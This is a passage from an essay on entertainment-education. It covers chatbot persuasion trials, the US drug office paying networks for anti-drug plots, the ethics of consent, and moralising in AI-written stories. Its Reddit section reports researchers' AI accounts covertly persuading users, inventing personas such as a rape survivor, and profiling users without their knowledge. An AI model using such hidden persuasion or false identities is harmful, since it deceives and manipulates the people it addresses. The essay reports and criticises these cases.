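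Most media effects shrink much faster than that. One likely reason is that the model could answer each person's actual objection. A drama's writers have to guess, which is why Sabido gave his transitional characters the doubts he expected viewers to have. In Slater and Rouner's theory, viewers accept a drama's lesson because they are too absorbed to object, whereas people told the chatbot their objections first and many still changed their minds.

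ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a later experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which belief in conspiracy theories fell whether or not participants knew they were talking to AI. One of the researchers told PsyPost that the effects were "modest at the individual level" (*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*). However, as Ashkinaze and colleagues note, other chatbots have increased belief in conspiracy theories, so the technique can work even when the conclusion is false.

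Conversation has also shifted views on vaccines. In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, 743 sceptics either talked to ChatGPT for three rounds or read a fact sheet that corrected common myths. The conversation reduced confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4 per cent and their intention to refuse a COVID vaccine by 4.3 per cent. The fact sheet's effects were under 1.9 per cent. These changes are much smaller than those Costello and his colleagues found, and they concern beliefs and intentions, not whether anyone got vaccinated.

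### More persuasive and less accurate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes chatbots more persuasive, which a campaign that relies on them will want to know. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, its instructions, how far it tailored its arguments to the person, and whether it had received extra training in persuasion.

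Extra training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent and better instructions by as much as 27 per cent, while tailoring mattered much less. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, or statements that sounded like them. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

This does not prove that the false claims persuaded people. A model that has to produce many factual claims may run out of accurate ones, so that persuasion and error increase together. In the conspiracy experiment, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. A persuasive chatbot can therefore be accurate, at least when it is arguing against something false and has plenty of evidence.

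A health office that tests many settings and keeps the most persuasive may still pick a misleading one, and the same could happen if it chose among a hundred versions of its HIV drama. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested political conversations, so the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may not be as strong in stories. A script is also easier to check than a chatbot, because a doctor can read all of it before the public does.

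### From intention to vaccination

The results of trials on the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine depend heavily on the outcome measured and the comparison used. HPV causes almost all cervical cancer, and the vaccine works best when given before people become sexually active, so parents usually make the decision. For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children were, or might have been, unvaccinated. On average, the parents rated their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

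In one trial, some parents talked for at least three minutes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and was given each parent's main reason for holding back. Others spent at least three minutes reading their own government's health information, and a third group got neither. Immediately afterwards, intentions to vaccinate were higher than in the third group by 0.48 standard deviations among parents who used the chatbot in its usual style, 0.33 among those who used a chattier version with short replies, and 0.53 among those who read the government text.

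After 45 days, only the parents who had read the government text were still more inclined to vaccinate than the parents who got nothing, by 0.17 standard deviations. No group reported more vaccinations. Parents in the chatbot groups were more likely to quit partway through, and nearly a third of all participants had dropped out by the last survey, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting effect. Newer models may argue better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but its fluent, personalised conversations did no better than about 600 words of government text.

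The chatbot would have looked like a success if it had not been compared with the government text. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," one of the researchers says in Scheffler's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. The health dramas that Doré and colleagues reviewed also looked far more effective when the comparison group got nothing.

An earlier American trial found that a chatbot raised parents' intentions more than an official brochure did. Sehgal and colleagues point out that the parents who used the chatbot spent much longer with it than others spent with the brochure, and that the researchers measured intentions in the same session.

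A field trial in China had a more impressive result, because it changed behaviour. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province and analysed data from 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. Parents in half of the classes got two weeks' access to a chatbot that took its answers from a database checked by health experts. The other half got whatever local promotion was already under way. Families had to pay for the vaccine, and the version most parents wanted was in short supply.

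By the end of the two weeks, 7.1 per cent of parents with the chatbot had had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 per cent of the comparison group. Most of these were bookings, which the parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group. In the chatbot group, 49 per cent of parents had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18 per cent in the comparison group.

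Yet the chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate or more confident in the vaccine. Willingness fell slightly in both groups. About seven in ten parents were willing from the start, so the chatbot probably helped some of them act on an intention they already had. Parents asked it about side effects, eligible ages, prices and how to book, and it could tell them where to go. The research team also sent a link every four days, which would have reminded parents about the vaccine even if they never opened it. The comparison group got no reminders, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the reminders.

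The two trials therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. A typical session with the Chinese chatbot lasted about three minutes, close to the minimum in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, so longer conversations do not explain the difference. The Chinese parents could return with practical questions while they were deciding, and could take those questions to a nearby health service. Sehgal and colleagues mention two other Chinese trials in which chatbots increased HIV self-testing and vaccination against pneumonia. Those chatbots were not pure language models, but they too were part of a health service.

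This is good news for the oldest part of entertainment-education. Sabido's epilogues sent viewers to literacy classes and clinics, and a chatbot could follow the epilogue by answering viewers' questions and helping them book appointments. The drama would have to attract people and interest them in the subject, and the chatbot would not need to persuade anyone unwilling.

*Effectiveness of Large Language Model-Based Chatbot* (2025) describes a registered trial that will test part of this idea. Researchers plan to give different groups of parents and female university students an HPV chatbot, a set of videos, both or neither, and then compare vaccination rates. The videos are scientific explanations, so testing a soap opera would still require another trial.

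## Public campaigns that hid their sponsor or purpose

People in a trial have usually agreed to take part, and researchers normally explain its purpose to them at some point. The audience of a public campaign may never learn that the campaign existed. A campaign can hide who paid for a story, for instance by placing a ministry's message in a commercial drama without naming the ministry. It can also hide that the story is meant to persuade, that AI wrote the script or plays the presenter, or that the story was tailored to the viewer's age, beliefs or search history.

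A campaign may disclose one of these but not another. A soap opera can name the aid agency that paid for it without mentioning that the agency wanted to promote contraception. People can usually tell that an online advertisement is trying to sell something, but few know why it was shown to them in particular.

The best-documented case is a campaign that began in the United States in 1998 and hid both its sponsor and its purpose.

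### Advertising time in exchange for plots

In late 1997 Congress approved a five-year, $1 billion plan to buy anti-drug advertising aimed mainly at teenagers. The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy, then headed by General Barry McCaffrey, ran the campaign. Congress required any network that sold the office advertising time to donate an equal amount, so the office in effect paid half price. The networks disliked this, especially once internet companies began competing for the same slots.

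In January 2000 the online magazine Salon revealed how the office had placated the networks. According to its article *Prime-time propaganda*, the campaign's director, Alan Levitt, and the head of its advertising agency devised an arrangement in the spring of 1998 that let networks count anti-drug storylines toward the advertising time they owed. The networks could then sell the slots this freed.

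The office valued an approved half-hour episode at three times the price of a 30-second advertisement on that show, and an hour-long episode at five times. A half-hour comedy whose slots cost $150,000 would earn its network $450,000. Advertising cost more on popular shows, so their networks earned more for the same plot. NBC redeemed $1.4 million of time through *ER*, apparently over several episodes, while the WB redeemed about $110,000 through *The Wayans Bros.*, which had low ratings.

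Levitt estimated that the networks had gained nearly $25 million by January 2000. *War on Drugs*, a briefing for Congress (Eddy, 2003), gives $21.8 million for the 1999 fiscal year alone. The two figures probably cover different periods. Storylines were secondary to the advertising, since the networks had to meet at least 51 per cent of their obligation with public service announcements.

Salon interviewed about 20 writers, producers and executives who worked on the shows and found perhaps one who knew about the money. John Tinker, an executive producer of *Chicago Hope*, had taken a call from an executive at News Corp., which part-owned the show, asking for an anti-drug episode. His team revived a script it had previously rejected, about young people after a rave, and added disasters including a death, a rape and a car crash. Tinker learned from Salon's reporter that the episode had been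 worth about half a million dollars.

The scheme was partly public. At a House hearing in February 2000, Representative John Dingell said that the *Los Angeles Times* had reported in August 1998 that the Fox Family network could count anti-drug episodes as donations. But Salon's *Propaganda for dollars* reports that Jim Kolbe, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the campaign, did not know about the credits until late 1999. Viewers of *ER* were even less likely to have known about them.

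The drug office also gave credit for material that audiences were unlikely to see as drama. According to Eddy, some magazines received credit for anti-drug articles or editorials, although the office's deputy director, Donald Vereen, told the hearing that it had decided not to pay for news. Next TV's *ESPN, VH1 Drug Tales Earned 1.7M in Ads* reports that ESPN also received credit for segments on drugs in sport. Levitt called these feature stories, and ESPN said the credits had not affected its coverage.

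### Did anyone change a script for money?

Salon reported that the drug office and its contractors saw scripts from most of the networks before broadcast, sometimes in several drafts, and suggested changes. One contractor said a script for the WB comedy *Smart Guy* originally showed two popular teenagers drinking or using drugs at a party. After the office commented, the show made them losers and moved them to a utility room. A WB executive confirmed that the White House had read and approved scripts.

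Some accounts say more than 100 scripts were reviewed, but Salon's figure of 109 is the office's count of shows with anti-drug themes, including shows that received no credit. That count had been 32 the previous March. The increase is consistent with the credits having encouraged these plots, though the office was also lobbying Hollywood in other ways.

The networks denied that they had changed scripts to earn more. *The White House, the Networks and TV Censorship* (House Committee on Commerce, 2000), the transcript of the February hearing, includes testimony from two of them. Alex Wallau of ABC said that in the first year ABC had sent the office tapes and plot summaries only after broadcast. When the office's representatives asked for scripts in advance the next year, ABC refused and met its whole obligation with announcements. Martin Franks of CBS said that CBS had submitted two scripts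 before broadcast, only to find out whether they qualified.

The figures partly support CBS. It owed the government $3 million of time and supplied about $2.8 million in announcements. It needed only $0.2 million of the $1.7 million it received in story credits, so it had little financial reason to rewrite a drama. Wallau said the arrangement had cost ABC at least $50 million in lost advertising, but this was a complaint about selling time at half price and donating more. Once a network had agreed to those terms, every credited episode recovered some of what it had given up.

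These denials leave much unexplained. The WB, which broadcast *Smart Guy*, did not testify. Fox did not testify either. It had submitted the *Chicago Hope* episode for credit without telling CBS, which broadcast it. Vereen first denied that the office screened scripts in advance. After Franks contradicted him, he agreed that networks had submitted scripts to find out if they would get credit, and said that the office's technical advice was a separate matter.

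A script can also change without anyone consciously trading a scene for money. The producer of *Smart Guy* may have thought the contractor was giving free expert advice, while the network's sales department knew how much approval was worth. McCaffrey insisted his office had never dictated content, which may be true, because offering money for approved plots gave it little need to. Within two weeks of Salon's report, he changed the rules so that the office would review episodes only after broadcast, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *White House issues new guidelines for reviewing TV scripts* (2000).

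### The two rulings

American law required broadcasters to announce, when they aired paid material, who had paid for it. In February 2000, the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) complained to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, that the networks had broken this rule. The commission replied in December.

The FCC first asked whether the credits counted as payment. The networks argued that they had shown anti-drug stories for years without reward. The WB compared the scheme to a university lending a professor for an on-air talk, which requires no announcement. The FCC rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the networks owed the government advertising time, so reducing that debt had value, even if they might have shown the same stories anyway.

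The FCC then asked whether the office had paid, or promised to pay, before each broadcast. It ruled for the networks on this question because the office decided on credit only after a show had aired, its guidelines were vague, and it had turned down a significant number of episodes. At most, the office had promised that it might pay. The FCC added that naming the office as sponsor every time would have misled viewers of the episodes that earned no credit.

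A network did have to name the sponsor of a repeat if it had already received credit for the episode and knew that it would get more for showing it again. The FCC warned the networks to do this in future but imposed no penalty, because the duty may have been unclear to them. NORML announced that the ruling was in its favour and that the networks should have identified the drug office, but the ruling required this only for some repeats.

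The reasoning is a defensible reading of the statute, but it lets sponsors avoid being named in the first broadcast, which usually draws the most viewers, by leaving the payment slightly uncertain. The WB had added a line to two episodes thanking the drug office for "technical guidance", but the FCC said this would not have been enough because it did not tell viewers about the payment.

By then the scheme was nearly over. Congress's spending bill for fiscal year 2001 barred credits for story content. The office's acting director formally ended them on 31 May 2001, according to Salon's *The quiet death of prime-time propaganda*. A spokeswoman said some shows had still received credit during that television season, which is hard to reconcile with the ban.

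The second ruling, an FCC order of 7 November 2002, mostly concerned announcements. The Ad Council, a charity that produces public service advertising, wanted stations to be allowed to run its anti-drug spots without naming the drug office. The FCC refused because the duty to name a sponsor depends on whether the station gets something of value, not on the message's content. NORML's *FCC Rules White House Drug Office Must Be Identified As Sponsor* adds that the order also covered dramas, but only those the office had approved for credit before they aired. The exception for first broadcasts therefore survived.

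Even so, by 2003 the drug office had supplied television stations with more ready-made news reports that did not tell viewers it was the source. GAO, the US government's auditor, found that these reports broke a legal prohibition and would have been lawful if they had identified their source. Other departments had similar problems. DWT's *FCC Proposes Fines for Political Sponsorship ID Violations* (2007) describes proposed fines of more than $70,000 for two station owners who had broadcast material without disclosing that the Department of Education had sponsored it.

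### The case for saying nothing

Vereen's main defence was that the messages were true. He told the House hearing that the campaign was "not propaganda" because every commercial had a scientific fact at its core. Congress had also given the campaign a mandate by funding it and mentioning collaboration with the entertainment industry. Representative Gene Green asked why anyone was shocked, since companies had long paid to put their products in films. He added that at least this money was not encouraging anyone to buy Diet Coke or Budweiser.

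Green had a point, because it would be odd to let brewers pay to have their products in a plot and forbid a health agency to reply. Jef Loeb, an advertising executive, gave the best answer at the hearing. He said that audiences know BMW has paid when James Bond drives one of its cars, but have no reason to suspect the government when a teenager in a drama refuses a joint. Loeb may have overestimated how much film audiences notice, but a brand name at least gives them a clue that someone has paid.

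Vereen's claim that the messages were simply true was about the commercials, and the credited dramas went well beyond medical facts. In *The Wayans Bros.*, smoking cannabis caused a breakdown that wrecked a character's career. Other approved episodes featured drug tests at work and for a school basketball team, and in *7th Heaven* a young teenager became a police informant on a minister's advice. A viewer could accept the science on drugs and still object to testing schoolchildren or recruiting them as informants. Those are political questions, and viewers might reasonably want to know when the government has paid for one side.

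In other settings, American law could require disclosure of a source even when the material was true. Robert Corn-Revere, a First Amendment lawyer, pointed out at the hearing that the government had required notices on Canadian films about acid rain because they came from a foreign state, and that no one had to show the films were false.

The other defence is that naming the sponsor would have made the campaign less effective. In a petition quoted in NORML's *Ad Council Challenges FCC Ruling* (2002), the Ad Council argued that identifying the drug office would damage the advertisements' credibility with young people and discourage organisations that might otherwise take part. Its president, Peggy Conlon, called the FCC's order "outrageous" and complained that it took away an important tool for keeping children off drugs, according to *FCC Says Anti-Drug Ads Must Identify White House Sponsorship*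 (2002). Philip Palmgreen, a communication researcher who helped design the campaign, told Salon that storylines could work better than advertisements. His reason was much the same as the one Slater and Rouner later gave, that viewers absorbed in a story argue less with its message.

This could well be right. In the experiment with *The OC*, viewers who noticed an attempt to persuade them resented it more. If a label led a few more teenagers to try heroin, that would be a serious harm. But in making this argument, the Ad Council also concedes that the sponsor's identity matters to the audience. Teenagers who would discount a message because it comes from the drug office are using information about the source, as adults do when they read a company's claims about its own product. As a compromise, Loeb suggested naming the government in the closing credits, after viewers had watched the story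 in the way Palmgreen wanted.

The campaign may also have had little effect to spoil. Eddy quotes a national evaluation from November 2002 that found little evidence that the campaign had directly helped young people. Those who had seen more of its messages were no more likely to hold anti-drug beliefs, and some attitudes to marijuana had got worse. The evaluation covered the whole campaign, which was mostly advertisements. The storylines may have done better, but nobody seems to have measured them separately.

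### Asking without paying

Ten years before the drug office's scheme, the Harvard School of Public Health got a health message into American television programmes without paying for any of the content. Its designated-driver campaign, which Jay Winsten launched in 1988, promoted the idea that one person in a group should stay sober and drive the others home. Winsten met Hollywood writers and producers and asked them to mention the idea, usually in a line or two of dialogue rather than a whole episode. Over four seasons, more than 160 prime-time programmes did so, including *Cheers* and *L.A. Law*. The networks also donated airtime for announcements.

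The writers knew who was asking and why, and their network lost nothing if they refused. These conditions protected them much better than the drug office did. Nobody paid for the dialogue, so there was no payment to announce. The arrangement resembles a university lending a professor, a comparison the WB had tried unsuccessfully. The drug office also had an unpaid advice service for writers, and even Corn-Revere, one of the office's strongest critics, saw no constitutional objection to that service.

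The Harvard campaign, however, hid its purpose from viewers about as well as the drug office did. Someone who heard a character in *Cheers* mention a designated driver would not normally have learned from the episode that a public health school had asked for the line. People have minded much less, partly because the request was so modest and so few people favour drunk driving. Drink-driving deaths fell in the years that followed, but states were also tightening their laws, so it is uncertain how much the campaign contributed.

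### Arguing with strangers on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment using only some Reddit accounts and a language model, without the television industry's cooperation that both of these campaigns needed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI-run accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, a forum with nearly four million members. People there state an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a point called a delta to any comment that changes their view. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it.

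Everyone on this forum knows that replies are meant to persuade, but the researchers hid that a university was behind the accounts, that AI had written the comments and that some comments were tailored to the user. To tailor them, the researchers used a second model to guess the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from previous posts. The AI also posed as a male victim of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

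According to the researchers' draft, the tailored comments earned a delta 18 per cent of the time and the untailored ones 17 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for ordinary users. The large gap between the comments and ordinary users is partly an uneven comparison, because some ordinary users write only a single sentence and few invent a trauma to win an argument. Tailoring made almost no difference, so the researchers profiled people without their knowledge for very little gain. Hackenburg and colleagues also found little benefit from tailoring in their far larger study of volunteers.

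The researchers argued that people had to be unaware of the AI for the test to be realistic, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could already do. They also said that one of them had checked every comment before it was posted. The Ad Council had likewise argued that disclosure would spoil the effect, but it wanted its messages to work. The researchers' argument is better because they were trying to find out whether such messages work, and they disclosed the experiment afterwards.

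The researchers could not use the other defence, because the AI argued against whatever opinion the user had posted, so it was not promoting any particular truth, and its life stories were false. The forum's rules also required users to disclose AI-written comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

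After the moderators complained, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on copies of old threads from the same forum, without deceiving anyone. But that method measures how persuasive outside raters find a comment, not whether the original poster changes their mind. The Zurich team could have come closer to measuring that by asking members to volunteer for a study and telling them that some replies over the next few months would come from AI, but not which ones. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than usual, and fewer people would have taken part.

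## Consent, and who decides what counts as prosocial

The Zurich researchers could have asked Reddit users to volunteer, but a broadcaster has no practical way of asking its audience. A doctor describes a treatment to one patient, who can ask questions and refuse it. A radio serial reaches millions of people, some of whom start listening in the second year, and the station can't leave out a storyline for the one listener who objects. An operation also works just as well after the surgeon has explained it, whereas several theories of how drama persuades imply that explaining the method would weaken it.

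Switching off does not protect people from all the effects either. If films in a Ugandan village make neighbours more willing to report violence, they change the position of every husband there, including those who stayed at home. A husband who beats his wife would have refused consent, and few people would say the film-makers needed it. Individual consent is therefore sometimes the wrong standard, even when it is obtainable. But broadcasters need some justification for changing what people think, and their defenders have offered several substitutes for consent.

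### Choosing to watch

Audiences choose their own programmes, so perhaps they accept whatever is in them. The Tanzanian serial *Twende na Wakati* supports this view. The Communication Initiative reports that in four annual surveys, between 70 and 85 per cent of the serial's listeners called it very educational. Most of them evidently knew it was teaching them something and kept listening.

The argument that people consent by tuning in is much weaker when the message is inside a show they already follow. Longtime viewers of *ER* had chosen a hospital drama, and no one told them that the government was now rewarding some of its plots. In a house with one radio, whoever controls the dial also chooses the program for everyone else.

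### Votes and signatures

An elected government can claim to act on behalf of the viewers it tries to persuade. In the early 1990s, the Dutch environment ministry worked with a broadcaster and a production company to put messages about household waste into a comedy, *Oppassen* (Take Care). Reinermann, Lubjuhn and colleagues (2014) report in *Entertainment-education* that the ministry first tested the messages on focus groups. Dutch voters could remove that government, and probably few of them objected to the advice.

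Voters seldom know about a particular script, though. Congress approved the American anti-drug campaign, yet the chairman of the subcommittee that funded it learned only in late 1999 that networks were earning credit for plots. The appeal to voters' consent is also partly circular, because voters are supposed to judge the government's policies, and a government that pays for dramas about those policies helps to form that judgement. This matters a good deal for a policy such as drug tests on schoolchildren, though hardly at all for household waste.

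Where elections provide little or no check, Sabido's signed values grid has to take the place of a vote. Reinermann and colleagues add commercial sponsors to the signatories. Officials and clergy may speak for many viewers, but the viewers did not choose them for this task, and a teenage girl has no say in the grid for a serial about contraception that a bishop signs.

### Writing with the audience

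Some producers try to include that girl in the process. The communication researcher Tufte, in *Entertainment-education in development communication*, sorts the field into three generations. The first treated viewers as targets who lacked information. The second began to involve them in the 1990s, though only "in an instrumental manner". In the third, which was just emerging when he wrote, members of a community start the process themselves and address unequal power as well as individual habits. His example is Puntos de Encuentro, a Nicaraguan organisation that had worked with women in their communities for about a decade before it made *El Sexto Sentido* (The Sixth Sense), the country's first telenovela, in 2001.

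Participation comes close to consent only if the participants can reject the project. A villager who corrects the dialogue of a family-planning serial makes it more persuasive, but she may have had no say in whether it should be made. A small writing group also may not represent its village, since in most villages husbands and wives, or the old and the young, would write different serials.

Even the third generation of entertainment-education starts with a diagnosis. Tufte borrows from the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire the idea of a "culture of silence", in which poor people come to accept the order that keeps them poor. That may well be true of some of them, but it gives an organiser who believes it a reason to discount what people say whenever they disagree with him. If a community, freely asked, wanted a drama in praise of arranged marriage, he could dismiss the request as a product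 of the culture of silence.

### What viewers would agree to

A sponsor might argue instead that viewers would consent if they understood the facts. This argument is most plausible when viewers already want the result. According to GiveWell, the number of children people considered ideal fell by 0.3 in the broadcast areas during the first two years of *Twende na Wakati*, and by 0.4 in Dodoma, where nobody could hear the serial. So the serial probably did not make anyone want a smaller family. If it increased the use of contraception, it helped people have the number of children they already wanted, and probably few of them would object.

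The age at which people thought women should marry rose by 0.9 years in the broadcast areas and by 0.1 in Dodoma. A father who favoured early marriage would not have agreed beforehand to a serial that changed his mind. He might approve afterwards, but his approval would be weak evidence, since the serial produced it. There may still be excellent reasons to discourage early marriage, starting with the girls' interests, but those reasons have to justify the serial without relying on the father's hypothetical consent.

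Another weakness of hypothetical consent is that the sponsor imagines the viewer's answer. A ministry convinced of its message will easily believe that any sensible viewer would accept it.

### Could the makers say it openly?

Under the publicity test, the makers must be able to defend their method openly to the people it targets, which is harder to pass by wishful thinking. The test descends from Immanuel Kant's principle that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its rule could not be made public. Harvard's designated-driver campaign passes easily, because its organisers could have told the audience of *Cheers* that they had asked for the line, and most viewers would not have minded. The anti-drug campaign does much worse, because the Ad Council itself argued that young people would trust the advertisements less if they knew which office was behind them.

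The test does not require a warning before every scene. Police forces can announce that they use unmarked cars without identifying each one. A health ministry could announce each year that it has paid for storylines in named programmes, and explain why. If the dramas still worked, their effect would not depend on the public's ignorance of the practice. If the ministry were afraid to make this announcement, that would be a strong reason to drop the plan.

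Makers can cheat on the publicity test by only imagining that they announce what they are doing, so an actual announcement is much more informative. A more serious limit is that the test can expose a hidden method but can't show that the message is good, so somebody still has to judge the message. A government that proudly broadcasts dramas praising obedient wives passes the test easily.

### Brown and Singhal's five questions

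The best-known attempt to set out what has to be judged is by Brown and Singhal, in *Ethical Considerations of Promoting Prosocial Messages Through the Popular Media* (1993). They ask:

1. Is it ethical to influence a society's beliefs and behaviour systematically with the techniques of communication and marketing?
2. Who is best qualified to say which messages are prosocial and which are antisocial?
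3. Is it ethical to aim a message at one group and leave others out?
4. May countries that control the media export their own values?
5. Should producers risk effects they did not intend?

They answer yes to the first question. They argue that films and programmes influence people whether or not anyone intends it, so banning everything persuasive would leave very little to watch, and that a free society needs persuasion. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks persuasion is wrong in itself, but it doesn't address hidden sponsors. Calling a message "prosocial" also assumes that somebody has already decided which conduct is good.

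Brown and Singhal say the primary ethical issue is determining "who will decide for whom what is prosocial". They don't trust governments, which can decide arbitrarily, or commercial producers, whose daytime soaps often showed sex between unmarried people but rarely showed pregnancies or infections. They rely instead on community norms and public debate, but don't say how a debate would produce a decision. In 2014, Reinermann and colleagues, including Singhal, still listed the question as one of at least eight unresolved dilemmas.

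Their opening examples show how hard it is to decide what counts as prosocial. One is a Bangladeshi film that taught parents to save a baby with oral rehydration. Another is *Superbook*, an animated series of Old Testament stories that an American Christian broadcaster was showing across the former Soviet bloc. Nearly everyone would call the film prosocial. Brown taught at a Christian university, but an atheist in Kiev or Tirana might have called *Superbook* missionary work.

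### Maude, Bhagwanti and Oshin

In a 1972 episode of the American comedy *Maude*, the middle-aged heroine finds she is pregnant and decides to have an abortion. Some viewers thought the episode prosocial and others found it deeply offensive. In 1985 *Cagney and Lacey* showed protesters outside an abortion clinic, and this time supporters of abortion rights complained. Brown and Singhal judge what is prosocial by what most members of a society think desirable, but that standard can't settle the question when the society is split. Sabido's method would not have helped either, because both sides appealed to the same principle, the right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness.

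The Indian serial *Hum Log* raises a worse problem, because majority opinion and the law may have conflicted there. Its producers meant the self-denying mother, Bhagwanti, as a warning. Brown and Singhal say that 80 per cent of the women who watched chose her as a positive role model, and that many men wrote in to say India needed more women like her. The 80 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with a later statement by Singhal and Rogers that viewers who admire the wrong character are usually a very small part of the audience. But if the figure is anywhere near right, most of these women approved of Bhagwanti, and the producers' message was antisocial by the majority definition. Judged by India's constitution, which promises women equality, the same message was prosocial.

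Researchers usually class such reactions as unintended effects, alongside the effect of *All in the Family*, a 1970s American comedy that mocked a bigot called Archie Bunker. Brown and Singhal write that prejudiced viewers identified with Archie and became more firmly prejudiced. The article they cite is subtitled "A Study in Selective Perception and Exposure", but selective perception and exposure concern what viewers see in a show and who watches it, not whether it changes them. Makers can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by testing drafts on the intended audience, but some viewers understand the lesson and reject it. A woman who admired Bhagwanti may have been one of them, and admiring the wrong character is about the only way a viewer can refuse a broadcast's lesson.

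*Oshin*, a Japanese serial about a poor girl who gets ahead through hard work, has been shown in at least 73 countries, according to Ajam Media Collective's *Tanakura Bazaar* (2021). In Iran it aired on Saturday nights as "Years Away from Home". According to Brown and Singhal, Ayatollah Khomeini suspended it when he learned that women were naming their children Oshin and calling her a model of women's emancipation. They cite only an earlier article of their own for this. They conclude that exporting values is ethical when the audience regards the influence as good for its community. Under that rule, whether it was ethical to export *Oshin* to Iran depends on whether the influence is judged by the women who named their daughters after her or by the head of state.

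Exported entertainment may worry people less than it did. *What The World's Poor Watch On TV* describes viewers in poor countries turning increasingly to local programmes. But local programmes can also have foreign funding, which viewers can't detect from an accent or subtitles.

### Two years without the serial

*Twende na Wakati* was a local programme, broadcast in Swahili on Tanzanian state radio, but the Communication Initiative names its producer as PCI-Media Impact, a New York charity. The decision to keep it off the air in Dodoma was also partly foreign. GiveWell quotes the agreement, which was between Tanzania's health ministry, Radio Tanzania and the University of New Mexico.

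Brown and Singhal raise Dodoma under their third question. They point out that the serial might have prevented unwanted pregnancies there. It also dealt with HIV, so a two-year delay could conceivably have led to deaths. The standard defence of a control group is that nobody yet knows whether the treatment works. That defence is fair here, given the mixed results, but anyone already assuring donors that such serials worked could not use it. The researchers also could not plead scarcity, as they might have with a limited supply of vaccine, because the Dodoma transmitter could have carried the serial at little extra cost.

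People in Dodoma could still get advice from other health programmes, and they had better access to family planning than the areas that got the serial first. By 1997, two years after the serial reached them, three-quarters had listened at least once, The Communication Initiative reports. The hardest part to defend is that three institutions made the choice for a whole region. The rest of the country was also in the experiment, as the treatment group.

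Later researchers have found better designs. In Rwanda, Paluck asked her comparison groups only to wait for *Musekeweya*. In the trial of a drama about forced marriage, Green and his co-authors randomly assigned Tanzanian villages to the drama or a placebo, so they withheld the drama only from people they had invited.

Foreign funding of family-planning drama raises a wider question of accountability, because an American agency that pays for a serial in Niger answers to Congress, and the serial's listeners can't vote for Congress. They had no say when the United States began its aid or when it ended most of it in 2025. The defenders' best reply is that the host government agreed, local writers wrote the scripts and many listeners wanted the contraceptives. All of this can be true while the donor still chooses the subject. PCI-Media Impact's *Callaloo*, a radio drama for 15 Caribbean countries,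 encourages islanders to protect mangroves and coral reefs as the sea rises. The advice is sensible, but the countries that contributed most to sea-level rise receive no similar serial from the islanders about their own conduct.

### What AI changes

A group that makes a serial with AI and posts it online needs no one's permission, and the Zurich researchers ran their Reddit experiment without the forum's approval. One advantage is that ministries and donors no longer decide alone what is prosocial, as they did when only they could afford to make drama. A women's group or a religious minority can now reply with a serial of its own. But Brown and Singhal relied on public debate, and people can't debate a campaign they don't know about.

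A sponsor who writes with a language model also takes on values that nobody put in the grid. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer the premise of each, and gave the premises to five language models. One of the five then answered about 300 questions on every story, human and AI. The clearest differences concerned moralising:

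| | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| Protagonist's own choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Resolution comes through understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |

The models' stories were preachier than the human writers' stories, although nobody had asked for that. They also tended to have plots in which the individual solves the problem or learns to live with it. Tufte objects to something similar in the first generation of entertainment-education, which tried to change individuals but not the conditions around them. A model's drama about a woman who can't afford the clinic could easily end with her finding inner strength, whereas a human writer might have her complain to the district office about the fees. However, the human stories came from anthologies, whose writers generally try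 not to preach, so the models' stories might have differed less from those of Sabido's scriptwriters.

Ambivalence matters for his method because the transitional character has to be half wrong for months. *The Storyteller in the Model (2026)* describes tests by Yi and colleagues in which models played virtuous characters well but got steadily worse as the characters became less moral. A model may therefore write a convincing grandmother who saves for school fees but an unconvincing father who doubts whether his daughter should go to school.

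AI-generated stories also tend to favour tradition by default. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Nearly everywhere, the hero lived in or returned to a small town and settled a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. This plot would be a poor starting point for a serial against child marriage. The study tested only one older model with one bare prompt, and *The AI Fiction Paradox (2026)* reports that the same model writes markedly different novels depending on the prompt and the working method. But Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared ten models and found their stories more alike than human ones, and the usual remedies, such as telling a model what to avoid, barely helped.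 A careful sponsor can probably steer its serial away from the default, but if many sponsors take less care, their serials will tell much the same story.

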